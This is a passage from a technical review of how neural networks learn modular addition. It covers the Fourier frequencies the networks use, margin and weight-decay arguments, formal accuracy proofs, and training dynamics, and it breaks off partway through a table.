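Zhong and colleagues found a similar case in the three weaker circles of their Pizza network. Removing these circles barely lowered accuracy, and using them alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. A weaker circle favours the right answer only if a and b are more than a quarter of a turn apart on the corresponding main circle, and counts against it otherwise. It can therefore serve as a correction, but it can't do the addition by itself.

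Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles form early in training because they help with pairs that the main circles handle badly. They suggest that weight decay later removes most of these circles' influence on the answer but leaves them visible in the embedding. If so, a spectrum can partly reflect how the network worked earlier in training.

A small peak can also be important, so its size does not show whether it is a leftover or a correction the network uses. Yip and colleagues found that a weaker wave at twice the main frequency makes a Pizza network's logits resemble a Clock's. In their networks trained from other random seeds, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice their main frequency.

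### Networks that generalise without clear peaks

Dropout produces the opposite mismatch. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout and trained three networks at each of three rates, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All six networks at the two lower rates generalised. The table compares these six with weight-decay networks of varying depth, modulus and amount of training data.

| Training | Gini coefficient, W_E | Gini coefficient, W_L | Logit variance explained by waves |
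|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.55–0.80 | 0.68–0.91 | 64%–99% |
| Dropout rate 0.2 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 71%–74% |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 86%–89% |

The networks with the lower dropout rate were slightly less accurate, at about 99.6% on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons for the flatter spectra. The networks may not have trained for long enough, since dropout seems to slow grokking. They also need redundancy, because dropout can switch off any neuron during training. Redundancy does not fully explain the flatness, since a network could copy the same few waves into more neurons without flattening its spectrum.

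A sparse embedding is therefore not necessary for generalisation. The logits of these networks still contain strong waves in a + b − c, but the evidence is a fit to a formula, which can't show whether the many weaker frequencies contribute to the answers or are only noise that dropout did not remove.

### Formal proofs

For a task this small, running a network on every pair is enough to verify its accuracy, but it doesn't test an explanation of how the network finds the answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes using such an explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy with less computation than checking every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to assume the worst case for that part, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

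Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this idea to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and they take the place of the numbers from 0 to p − 1. The verification program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which its right answer can lead.
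3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count a pair as proved if the margin is larger than the difference.

The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

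Wu and colleagues also tested an older explanation, that neurons respond to cosets. It gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, although earlier ablations had seemed to support it. When they repeated those ablations on a network that could not work the way the explanation describes, the results again seemed to support it. They conclude that ablations can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. The reverse is true of proofs, because a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor one may only mean that the proof's estimates were too conservative.

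For modular addition, the closest equivalent is Yip and colleagues' upper limit on the error of the hidden layer in Pizza networks. In the networks they trained from other random seeds, the actual error was small, but the median limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive limit that ignores the explanation. These limits apply to the hidden layer's error in approximating an integral, and do not guarantee a level of accuracy.

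### When an explanation is complete

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out formal conditions for an explanation and applies them to the modular addition transformer. Matching the network's final answers is not enough. Each step of the proposed algorithm must also match what the corresponding part of the network computes. Combined with the ablation results, this suggests five requirements for calling a circuit complete:

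1. The unaltered network answers unseen pairs correctly.
2. The quantities that it reads out follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and not just any periodic pattern. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses this check on a network that produces its answers as images.
3. Keeping only the proposed waves preserves the loss as well as the accuracy.
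4. Removing them ruins the answers on training pairs as well as unseen ones, and does more damage than removing random frequencies.
5. A formula can replace each stage of the network, from the embedding to the logits, with a known limit on the combined error.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer meets the first three requirements and most of the fourth, since removing any frequency outside the key set does not harm its performance. It meets the fifth only in part. Formulas can replace the attention weights and 433 of the 512 neurons with almost no change in the loss, but the other 79 neurons have no formula, and no one has derived a limit on the combined error. The evidence is therefore strong that this network uses waves of five frequencies to compute its answers, but less complete on how its hidden layer produces them.

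## How many frequencies a network uses

Nanda and colleagues' transformer adds using five of the 56 available frequencies, while He and colleagues' two-layer network uses all 11 available at p = 23. Both add correctly, so the task does not determine how many frequencies a network uses. The number depends on the network's design, the modulus and how the network is trained.

### Why one frequency is rarely enough

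In principle, one frequency is enough. Wang and colleagues proved that, in their ReLU construction with random, independent phases, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows without limit. This holds for any choice of nonzero frequencies, including the same one for every neuron. The result doesn't give the number of neurons a real network would need.

A single frequency leaves only a narrow margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. A wave of height 1 gives the right answer a logit of 1 and its nearest neighbour on the circle a logit of cos(2π/p), so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/p). This is about 2π²/p², or 0.0015 at p = 113. When p is prime, every frequency has this same margin, because changing the frequency only reorders the candidates around the circle. The transformer's test loss corresponds to margins of about 20, and a single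 wave would have to be about 13,000 high to produce them.

A sum of several waves singles out the right answer much better than one wave does, because all the waves peak there, while their other peaks fall in different places and partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues call this constructive interference. The table gives the height of each key wave at several distances from the right answer, along with the equally weighted sum of those heights.

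| Distance | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.39 |

At distance 8, frequency 14 barely distinguishes the wrong candidate from the right one, but frequency 35 is close to its minimum. At distance 16 both are high, and frequency 52 pulls the sum down. (Nanda and colleagues give −0.56 for frequency 52 at this distance, but the correct value is −0.65.)

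The sum of 2.59 at distance 16 is the highest for any wrong candidate, so the five waves have a margin of 2.41. Adding them one at a time shows where the margin comes from:

| Frequencies | Margin | Margin as a share of total height |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 0.2% |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 2% |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 14, 35, 52, 41 | 1.10 | 28% |
| 14, 35, 52, 41, 42 | 2.41 | 48% |

With all five, a margin of 20 needs waves only about 8 high.

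The trained network gives the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 about 1.5 times as much weight as the other three. If we rescale the weights so that they still add up to 5, the margin is about 2.5, and the closest wrong candidate is at distance 22 instead of 16. The unequal weights therefore make little difference to the margin.

### Counts in trained transformers

Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of 32 networks that generalised. The last column gives the number in each network.

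| Setting | p | Available | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup, five random starts | 113 | 56 | 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 |
| Training on 40%, 50%, … 90% of pairs | 113 | 56 | 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 4 |
| Two transformer layers | 113 | 56 | 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 |
| Smaller modulus | 53 | 26 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Similar modulus | 109 | 54 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| Dropout rate 0.2, no weight decay | 113 | 56 | 9, 8, 8 |
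| Dropout rate 0.5, no weight decay | 113 | 56 | 6, 5, 7 |

All 26 networks with weight decay have between two and five key frequencies. The amount of training data has no clear effect on the number. The only network with two, trained on 80% of the pairs, may have a weaker third one that the count missed. The average number rises from 3.2 at p = 53 to 4.2 at p = 109, but the networks at p = 53 also had five times as much weight decay, so the modulus may not be the only cause.

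The dropout networks have five to nine key frequencies, although their flatter spectra make this number less certain.

Recurrent networks fall in between: *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* reports six to eight significant frequencies across its training runs. The rank of the weight matrices was always twice the number of frequencies. The paper leaves open why the number is small. In a conference talk, *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, Abbott and Machta reported that much simpler networks also learn only a few frequencies, so attention is not needed for this.

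### Networks that use every frequency

Two-layer networks that receive one-hot vectors directly behave differently from the transformers. He and colleagues' network and the one in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* both use every available frequency. Both were trained on the complete table of pairs, which might have explained the difference.

McCracken and colleagues instead traced the number of frequencies to the network's design. They trained fully connected networks on 90% of the pairs at moduli from 59 to 66, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and the same learning rate and weight decay throughout. With one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, the networks learned all the available frequencies, about 30. Adding either a trainable embedding matrix, with 128 entries per input number, or more hidden layers sharply reduced that number. Networks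 other than transformers can therefore learn a small number of frequencies. Most of the transformers studied have a trainable embedding, which would account for their low counts.

Depth has a weaker effect in networks that already have an embedding, where extra layers reduce the number of frequencies only slightly while the loss and the margins improve. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's calculation and so amplify the right answer, which would let a deeper network use fewer frequencies.

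The two-hidden-layer networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have one-hot inputs and no embedding matrix. At p = 31, they keep 97% test accuracy with only the strongest eight of their 15 frequencies. Eight is more than a transformer typically uses.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared transformers and fully connected networks by how much of the embedding matrix's energy lies in its five strongest frequencies. All had sparse spectra, but the comparison does not cover two-layer networks that use one-hot inputs directly. The paper therefore overgeneralizes when it calls sparse Fourier representations a universal property of networks that grok modular addition.

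### A logarithmic estimate

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies are enough for a useful margin. In their model, a network has m frequencies, drawn at random, and the logit for candidate c is the sum of the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), each with height 1. The right answer then has a logit of m. They ask when it leads every wrong candidate by more than δm, where δ is a chosen share of the total height. According to their theorem, this happens with probability at least ρ if

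m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The logarithm arises because a wrong candidate can score nearly as high as the correct answer only if almost all the waves are close to their peaks there. The chance of this shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of wrong candidates grows only in proportion to p. A modest increase in m can therefore offset a large increase in p.

For p = 113 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is ln(31.4) − 1 = 2.45, and 2 ln 113 is 9.45. For a probability of one half, the term with ρ is zero, so m must exceed 9.45/2.45 = 3.9, and four frequencies are enough. For a probability of 0.9, that term adds 3.22 to the numerator, which raises the threshold to 5.2, and six frequencies are enough.

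The answer depends strongly on the chosen margin:

| Margin share, δ | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.156 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.48 | 11 | 15 |

The last row uses the margin share of Nanda and colleagues' five key frequencies. The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not a necessary one, so a network with five can still reach this margin. In the middle row, δ is π/e³, which reduces the condition at even odds to m > ln p. McCracken and colleagues point out that this gives about 4.5 at p = 89 and p = 91, in line with their trained networks. But they chose this δ to simplify the formula and say it is unclear which values best describe a real network, so the agreement is not a successful prediction.

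The proof is also approximate. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and treats whole-number frequencies as continuous. Its last step uses a rough approximation to the gamma function that makes the result more conservative. Before that step, the formula with δ = 0.1 and p = 113 gives a probability of 56% for three frequencies, 89% for four and 97% for five, so three are enough for even odds and five for a probability of 0.9.

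Two assumptions matter more. The first is that all waves have equal height, which is not quite true of the trained transformer but changes its margin very little. The second is that the frequencies are random and independent. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 networks at p = 91. Each of the 45 frequencies appeared roughly 10,000 times, an average of about 4.5 frequencies per network. But the frequencies were not independent. A network with frequency 2 was less likely to also have frequency 1 or 4. Wherever a wave is near its peak, the wave with twice its frequency is also near a peak, so such a pair is worse at separating wrong candidates from the right one. Trained networks can therefore have better combinations of frequencies than random choice would give.

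To test how the number of frequencies a network uses grows with the modulus p, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers at moduli from 7 to 4,013 and fully connected networks at moduli up to 4,999. A logarithmic curve fitted the number closely for both prime and composite moduli. Over the transformers' range, the number of available frequencies rises from 3 to 2,006, while ln p rises only from 1.9 to 8.3.

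Network width and weight decay changed along with the modulus p in this experiment. The transformers' embedding vectors grew with p, and the fully connected networks had 8p hidden neurons. Weight decay fell from 0.0001 to 0.000006 in the transformers, and from 0.005 to 0.0000005 in the fully connected networks. The experiment shows that the number of frequencies can stay small at large moduli, but it can't separate the effect of p from the effects of width and weight decay.

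McCracken and colleagues found networks with a single frequency only at the edge of the range of training settings that worked. These networks had an average margin of 2.82, and margins increased with the number of frequencies.

### Margin and number of neurons

Networks use more than one frequency because doing so widens the margin. He et al. measured the benefit directly at p = 23. They built networks by hand with 128 equally strong neurons and divided the neurons among different numbers of frequencies. For each number of frequencies, they averaged the loss over every possible choice.

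| Frequencies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Using all the frequencies gave the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. These networks, like the Pizza algorithm, do poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and part of the gain comes from additional frequencies compensating for this.

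Transformers use only about four or five frequencies, which the margin cannot explain. If a larger margin were all that mattered, they would use every frequency, as the maximum-margin theorem predicts for two-layer networks with one-hot inputs.

A shortage of neurons is not a convincing explanation either. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) notes that the maximum-margin theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 at p = 113. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 512. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but 512 neurons would still be enough for about nine per frequency if the network used all 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found that wider networks learned fewer frequencies, in experiments with 128 to about 8,000 neurons. If neurons were the limit, wider networks should have learned more frequencies.

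The transformer's embedding vectors are long enough to represent all 56 frequencies. Each frequency takes up two directions, so all 56 need 112, and the vectors have 128 entries.

### The cost of each frequency in weights

A more promising explanation is that an embedding matrix changes how heavily weight decay penalises the use of many frequencies. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which depends on the amplitude of the waves.

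In a two-layer ReLU network with one-hot inputs, let U be the sum of the squared input weights of all neurons with a given frequency, and suppose that their squared output weights also sum to U. The height of that frequency's wave in the logits is then proportional to U, and the squared weights total 2U. Since this total is proportional to the height, dividing the same total height among more frequencies does not increase the sum of squared weights. More frequencies also give a wider margin for the same total height, so using all of them requires the smallest sum of squared weights for a given margin.

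An embedding matrix adds another factor, e, the size of the wave in the embedding, which all neurons of that frequency share. The height is now eU and the penalty is e² + 2U. For a given height h, the penalty is smallest when e = h^(1/3), where it equals 3h^(2/3). A wave eight times as high therefore has only four times the penalty, and a few high waves have a smaller total penalty than many low ones with the same total height.

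This saving outweighs the wider margin in some networks but not in others. At p = 113, all 56 frequencies at equal height give a margin slightly larger than their total height, while the five key frequencies give a margin of 48% of theirs. For the same margin, the five would cost about twice as much as all 56 in a network without an embedding, but about a quarter less in a network with one.

This calculation is a sketch. It leaves out the attention heads and the final matrix that produces the logits, and it assumes that the frequencies don't share weights. But it agrees with McCracken and colleagues' experiments, in which adding an embedding reduced the number of frequencies. Extra hidden layers add factors to the product, so they should also reduce the number. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number drops.

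### A prediction that every frequency should appear

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) makes the opposite prediction for transformers, that weight decay should spread the computation over every available frequency. In its model, the weight decay penalty on a wave is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so two waves of half the height have half the total penalty of one full-height wave. The predictions differ because they assume different relationships between penalty and height. Schiffman's assumption fits a network in which each height depends on one weight, but in a real network each height is a product of weights from several layers.

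His formula also makes the height of frequency k proportional to 1 − cos(2πk/p), because it includes only the gap between the right answer and the candidate next to it. If the gaps to all p − 1 wrong candidates matter equally, his cost assumption gives equal heights. Every frequency appears in both cases, so the main prediction doesn't depend on this choice.

Schiffman tested the prediction on two-layer transformers at p = 53. They grokked after about 800 epochs, and he continued training for 20,000. To count the frequencies, he fitted a matrix to the change in the second layer's activations when the answer increases by 1, then counted the rotations in that matrix. The count rose towards all 26 possible frequencies when he left weight decay on, but stayed small when he switched it off after grokking.

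The additional frequencies were mostly spare copies. The number of directions sufficient for the task remained stable, but the number that had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance increased greatly. Counting rotations also gives weak and strong frequencies equal weight, so the result can't be compared directly with a count of peaks in a spectrum.

The experiment is still hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' results. They trained their main network for 40,000 epochs with weight decay on throughout, and it ended with five key frequencies. Their networks at p = 53 had three or four. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Schiffman's networks also used dropout, which was associated with higher frequency counts in Nanda and colleagues' experiments. He used dropout whether or not he switched off weight decay, so dropout alone can't explain the difference between his two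 groups, but weight decay may spread the computation across more frequencies only when combined with dropout.

The training rule can also change how widely a network spreads its computation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, giving every neuron's gradient the same size raised the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer from 154 to 254 out of 256. This number measures how evenly the neurons share the outgoing weights. Training loss changed by only a few percent, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. These networks also depended less on their strongest frequencies. A formula for the number of frequencies would therefore have to include the training rule, the modulus and the network's design, and neither the logarithmic estimate nor Schiffman's model includes all three.

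## How training selects frequencies

Before training, a neuron's weights are random and contain every frequency in roughly similar amounts. After training, most neurons have nearly all their weight at one frequency. The weights become waves because of the structure of the addition table, and each neuron keeps only one frequency because of the way small random weights grow during training.

### The widest margin

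Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights give a network the largest margin, meaning the smallest gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong logit over all pairs (a, b). Scaling up every weight by the same factor widens the margin without changing any answer, so they compared networks whose weights have the same overall size.

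Their theorem applies to two-layer networks with squared activations, like Gromov's, under these assumptions:

- The modulus p is a prime greater than 2, and the inputs are one-hot vectors.
- The network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and no bias terms.
- The data are the complete table of p² pairs.
- The size of the weights is the L2,3 norm. To compute it, take the length of each neuron's list of 3p weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root.

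If this norm is 1, the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

In any network that reaches the maximum margin, every active neuron has the same form as in Gromov's hand-built solution. Its three lists are waves with the same height and frequency, and its output shift is the sum of its two input shifts. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. Single frequencies, matching input and output frequencies, and phase alignment therefore follow from maximising the margin.

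The proof first replaces the highest wrong logit with the average wrong logit, which lets each neuron contribute separately. Averaged over all pairs, one neuron contributes

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over all j except 0

Each term multiplies the sizes of three components at the same frequency. A neuron of fixed length with all its power at one frequency contributes 1, in relative units. If it splits its power equally between two frequencies, each of the three sizes falls by a factor of √2, so each frequency contributes 0.35 and the total is 0.71. Splitting it equally among five gives a total of 0.45. Mixing frequencies therefore reduces how much a neuron of a given length contributes.

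The network as a whole still needs every frequency. At the maximum margin, all wrong answers have the same logit, because otherwise the highest of them would exceed the average. The logits for each pair then form a spike at the right answer, and a spike contains every frequency equally.

The L2,3 norm is an unusual choice. In a network with squared activations, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so one neuron with a weight vector of length 2 can produce the same output as eight neurons with weight vectors of length 1. The L2,3 norm is the same for both arrangements. Under ordinary weight decay, which adds up squared weights, the penalty is 4 for the single neuron and 8 for the group, which favours a few large neurons. The conclusion that every frequency appears may therefore not hold under ordinary weight decay.

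The link to training is also indirect. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the weights with the lowest regularised loss approach the maximum margin as the regularisation shrinks to zero, but gradient descent may not find those weights. In their experiments, networks with squared activations and an L2,3 penalty did approach the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's embedding was at one frequency. For ReLU networks with an ordinary squared penalty, the share of power at one frequency was around 0.9. Morwani and colleagues also constructed weights that fit every pair without a sparse spectrum, but these had a smaller margin.

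### Shifts in the addition table

Wang and colleagues started from the training data instead of the best final weights. For a fixed first input a, each value of the second input b is equally likely, and the answer is a + b mod p. These probabilities form a p × p matrix with 1/p in row b and column a + b mod p, and 0 everywhere else. For p = 7 and a = 2, the nonzero entries in rows 0 to 6 are in columns 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 0 and 1.

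Multiplying a list by this matrix shifts the list by a positions and divides it by p. Shifting by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as shifting by 3 and then by 2, so the matrices for all values of a commute. They therefore share a set of eigenvectors, the Fourier waves, which each matrix only multiplies by a number.

The shift matrices enter the gradient because training starts from small weights. Near zero, a smooth activation function is approximately

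σ(h) ≈ c₁h + ½c₂h²

and softmax gives every answer a probability close to 1/p. The terms with c₁ cancel to leading order because, for any fixed a, every answer is equally common. With weight decay λ, the input weight for a then changes at the rate

du(a)/dt ≈ c [(1/p) Σ v(b) w(a + b) − (average of v)(average of w)] − λu(a), summed over b

where c is a constant. The sum compares the list v with a shifted copy of w. A Fourier transform turns this comparison into a separate product for each frequency, and the product of the averages affects only frequency 0.

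Wang and colleagues compared this approximation with the gradients of actual networks and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The theory also predicts that the activation function needs a second-order term. In their experiments, networks with a linear activation could hardly fit the training set, and networks with tanh, which has no such term, generalised poorly. Squared activations and ReLU both worked well with suitable weight decay, although the derivation does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

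Their networks trained on 80% of the table, so the shift matrices are only approximate. If the training pairs are a random sample with correct labels, the average gradient still follows the shifts, and the sampling error shrinks as the sample or the modulus grows.

### Waves without a neural network

If waves come from the shifts in the table, other kinds of models should learn them too. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested recursive feature machines, which have no hidden neurons and do not use backpropagation. Such a machine repeatedly fits a kernel model, which predicts answers from similarities between examples. After each fit, it computes a matrix called the average gradient outer product, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each direction of the input, and uses this matrix to transform the inputs before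 fitting the next model.

On modular arithmetic, the learned matrices consisted of circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one position. A circulant matrix is a weighted sum of shift matrices, so its eigenvectors are the same Fourier waves. Mallinar and colleagues proved that kernel machines with these features carry out the Fourier multiplication algorithm. They also found similar blocks in fully connected neural networks. When they transformed the training data with random block-circulant matrices, neural networks learned the task far faster.

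These results support the view that waves come from the task rather than from a particular kind of network. But they don't explain why a neuron has only one frequency, because a circulant matrix can give every frequency equal weight.

### One set of equations for each frequency

In the network that Wang and colleagues studied, a neuron has separate weights for a and b. Write û_k, v̂_k and ŵ_k for the components of its three lists at frequency k, and an asterisk for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the angle. While the weights are small,

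dû_k/dt ≈ C v̂_k* ŵ_k − λû_k

dv̂_k/dt ≈ C û_k* ŵ_k − λv̂_k

dŵ_k/dt ≈ C û_k v̂_k − λŵ_k

where C is a positive constant. No other frequency and no other neuron appears in these equations.

He and colleagues derived a similar system for networks that use the same input weights for a and b. They assumed squared activations, the complete table and no weight decay. Let α be the height of the neuron's input wave at some frequency, β the height of its output wave, and D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment, where φ is the input shift and ψ is the output shift. Then

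dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The first two equations say that well-aligned waves grow, and that larger waves grow faster. By the third, the misalignment moves towards zero. (The main text of the paper prints 4β − α²/β in the last equation, but an appendix table has the correct plus sign. With a minus sign, a neuron whose input wave was more than twice as high as its output wave would drift out of alignment.)

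These equations are closely related to the margin theorem. He and colleagues point out that lowering the cross-entropy loss while the weights are small is almost the same as raising the average margin. Early training therefore increases the same sum of three-way products that appears in the proof by Morwani and colleagues.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

The simplest case is a frequency whose three components all have size r and are perfectly aligned. Without weight decay, the equations of Wang and colleagues reduce to

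dr/dt = Cr²

with the solution r(t) = r(0) / (1 − C r(0) t). Suppose one frequency in a neuron starts at 0.12 and another at 0.10.

| Time | First frequency | Second frequency | Ratio | First frequency's share of their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 4/C | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 6/C | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 8/C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6 | 97% |

Growth is proportional to r², so the larger frequency also has the higher percentage growth rate, and the ratio rises above 1.2. If growth were proportional to r, as with compound interest, the ratio would stay at 1.2. Neither frequency suppresses the other. Both grow, but the second ends up much smaller than the first.

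According to the formula, the first frequency's amplitude becomes infinite at time 8.3/C and the second's at time 10/C. A real network stops following the equations before then, because large logits change the softmax probabilities. But the frequency with the earlier predicted time still outgrows the other.

Misalignment delays growth. If the three components have equal size but their phases differ from alignment by an angle δ, the equations become

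dr/dt = Cr² cos δ

dδ/dt = −3Cr sin δ

Solving them gives these blow-up times:

| Starting misalignment | Starting size 0.12 | Starting size 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.3/C | 10.0/C |
| 60° | 9.0/C | 10.8/C |
| 90° | 10.1/C | 12.1/C |
| 120° | 12.2/C | 14.6/C |
| 150° | 17.0/C | 20.4/C |

An aligned frequency of size 0.10 therefore narrowly beats one of size 0.12 that starts 90 degrees out of alignment. If a frequency starts more than 90 degrees out, the cosine is negative, so its size shrinks until its phases turn to within 90 degrees of alignment, and then grows.

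He et al. call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's random starting size and misalignment act like a ticket. They prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates the neuron with high probability. Their evidence for the effect of starting size comes from experiments that varied both quantities. After 10,000 training steps, frequencies were largest if they had started large and well aligned.

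In a small test at p = 7, Wang and colleagues checked the prediction neuron by neuron. They trained a network of 50 neurons on the complete table, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and also ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of these it was the predicted one. Guessing among the three available frequencies would be right about a third of the time.

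Each neuron settles on a frequency by chance, independently of the others, so a wide network ends up with many different frequencies. This fits the two-layer networks that use every available frequency. It doesn't explain why a typical transformer uses only four or five, since all its neurons take input from the same embedding matrix and so don't develop independently.

### How the phases align

The phases usually align while the weights are still small. In the equations of He and colleagues, suppose that the input and output waves start at the same height, and let R be the factor by which the output wave has grown. Then

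sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1))

where D(0) is the starting misalignment. If it is 90 degrees, the output wave has grown by only 54% when the misalignment is down to 10 degrees, and it has roughly tripled when the misalignment reaches 1 degree. A small starting size therefore keeps the approximation valid for long enough to explain alignment.

The one exception is a misalignment of exactly 180 degrees, where the sine is zero and the phases don't turn. But any small deviation from 180 degrees grows, so random starting weights avoid this case with probability 1.

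Alignment fixes the relation between a neuron's input and output shifts but not their values. He et al. proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, input shifts that start evenly spread around the circle stay evenly spread while each output shift becomes double its input shift. The even spread provides the phase symmetry that lets the neurons' unwanted waves cancel in the majority vote.

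With squared activations, the same rapid growth can also let a few neurons that happen to start well aligned dominate the output before the others develop. He et al. found that this often made training unstable, whereas neurons in ReLU networks grew to similar sizes.

ReLU doesn't preserve single frequencies exactly. When He and colleagues started each ReLU neuron with one frequency k, small waves also appeared at 3k, 5k and other odd multiples in the input weights, and at 2k, 3k and other multiples in the output weights. They proved that the gradient at the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r². Their formal statement restricts the output weights, not the input weights, to odd multiples, which contradicts their experiment. A direct calculation supports the experiment, because averaging the neuron's activation over all pairs with sum c gives a multiple of |cos(πkc/p + φ)|, which contains both even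 and odd multiples of k. This leakage may be why the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues had about 0.9 of their power at one frequency instead of nearly all of it.

### Weight decay sets a threshold

With weight decay, an aligned frequency of size r follows

dr/dt = Cr² − λr

The growth term exceeds the decay term only if r is above λ/C, so a frequency that starts above this threshold grows, and one that starts below it shrinks towards zero.

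Suppose λ/C is 0.11. The frequency that starts at 0.12 is just above the threshold, so it still takes off, but weight decay delays this from time 8.3/C to 22.6/C. By then, the frequency that started at 0.10 has shrunk to 0.05, though it too would have grown without weight decay.

For frequencies that are not aligned, Wang and colleagues express the condition in terms of the blow-up time. Let s be the time at which a frequency would blow up without weight decay, in units where C = 1. The frequency survives if

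s < C/λ

A misaligned frequency takes longer to blow up, so it has to start larger to survive. At a starting misalignment of 90 degrees, the threshold rises by 21%, from 0.11 to about 0.134, so the frequency that started at 0.12 would die out.

If none of a neuron's frequencies passes the threshold, all of the neuron's weights shrink towards zero. Wang and colleagues saw this happen to most neurons in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons at p = 113. The weights of a few neurons grew, and all of those neurons had a strongly dominant frequency. Accuracy rose as they grew. The threshold may also explain why a network learns nothing when weight decay is too strong, since no neuron then starts above it.

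The equations do not explain why that network needed weight decay to generalise. They predict that the fastest frequency in each neuron would take over even without weight decay, but without it the network memorised its training pairs. The difference must come from effects that the equations leave out, such as the missing part of the table and the behaviour of larger weights. Wang and colleagues limit their analysis to the main gradient terms in one phase of training.

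### Learning frequencies one at a time

With one-hot inputs, the task treats all frequencies alike, and the frequency each neuron learns depends on the random starting weights. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, changed the input so that the task favours some frequencies. They chose a template, a list of *p* numbers, and represented each number *a* by the template shifted by *a* positions. The network receives the shifted templates for *a* and *b* and must output the one for *a* + *b*. One-hot inputs are the special case in which the template is a single spike.

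They trained two-layer networks with squared activations and a squared-error loss, starting from very small weights. The loss fell in steps, with long flat stretches between sudden drops. Their theory, alternating gradient flows, divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. It repeats two stages:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards weights that match the remaining error as closely as possible. Its length grows slowly until the first neuron becomes large enough to affect the output.
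2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons.

Let x̂(k) be the Fourier component of the template at frequency k. The best match for a dormant neuron is a set of aligned waves at the frequency where |x̂(k)| is largest, and its strength is proportional to |x̂(k)|³. Six or more active neurons with that frequency can remove it completely from the error, which lowers the loss by |x̂(k)|²/p. The remaining error has the same form without that frequency, so training then selects the frequency with the next largest |x̂(k)|.

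The paper's example has p = 20 and a network of 18 neurons. The template contains three frequencies, and the formulas give these values:

| Frequency | Size in the template | Strength of match, relative to frequency 1 | Loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
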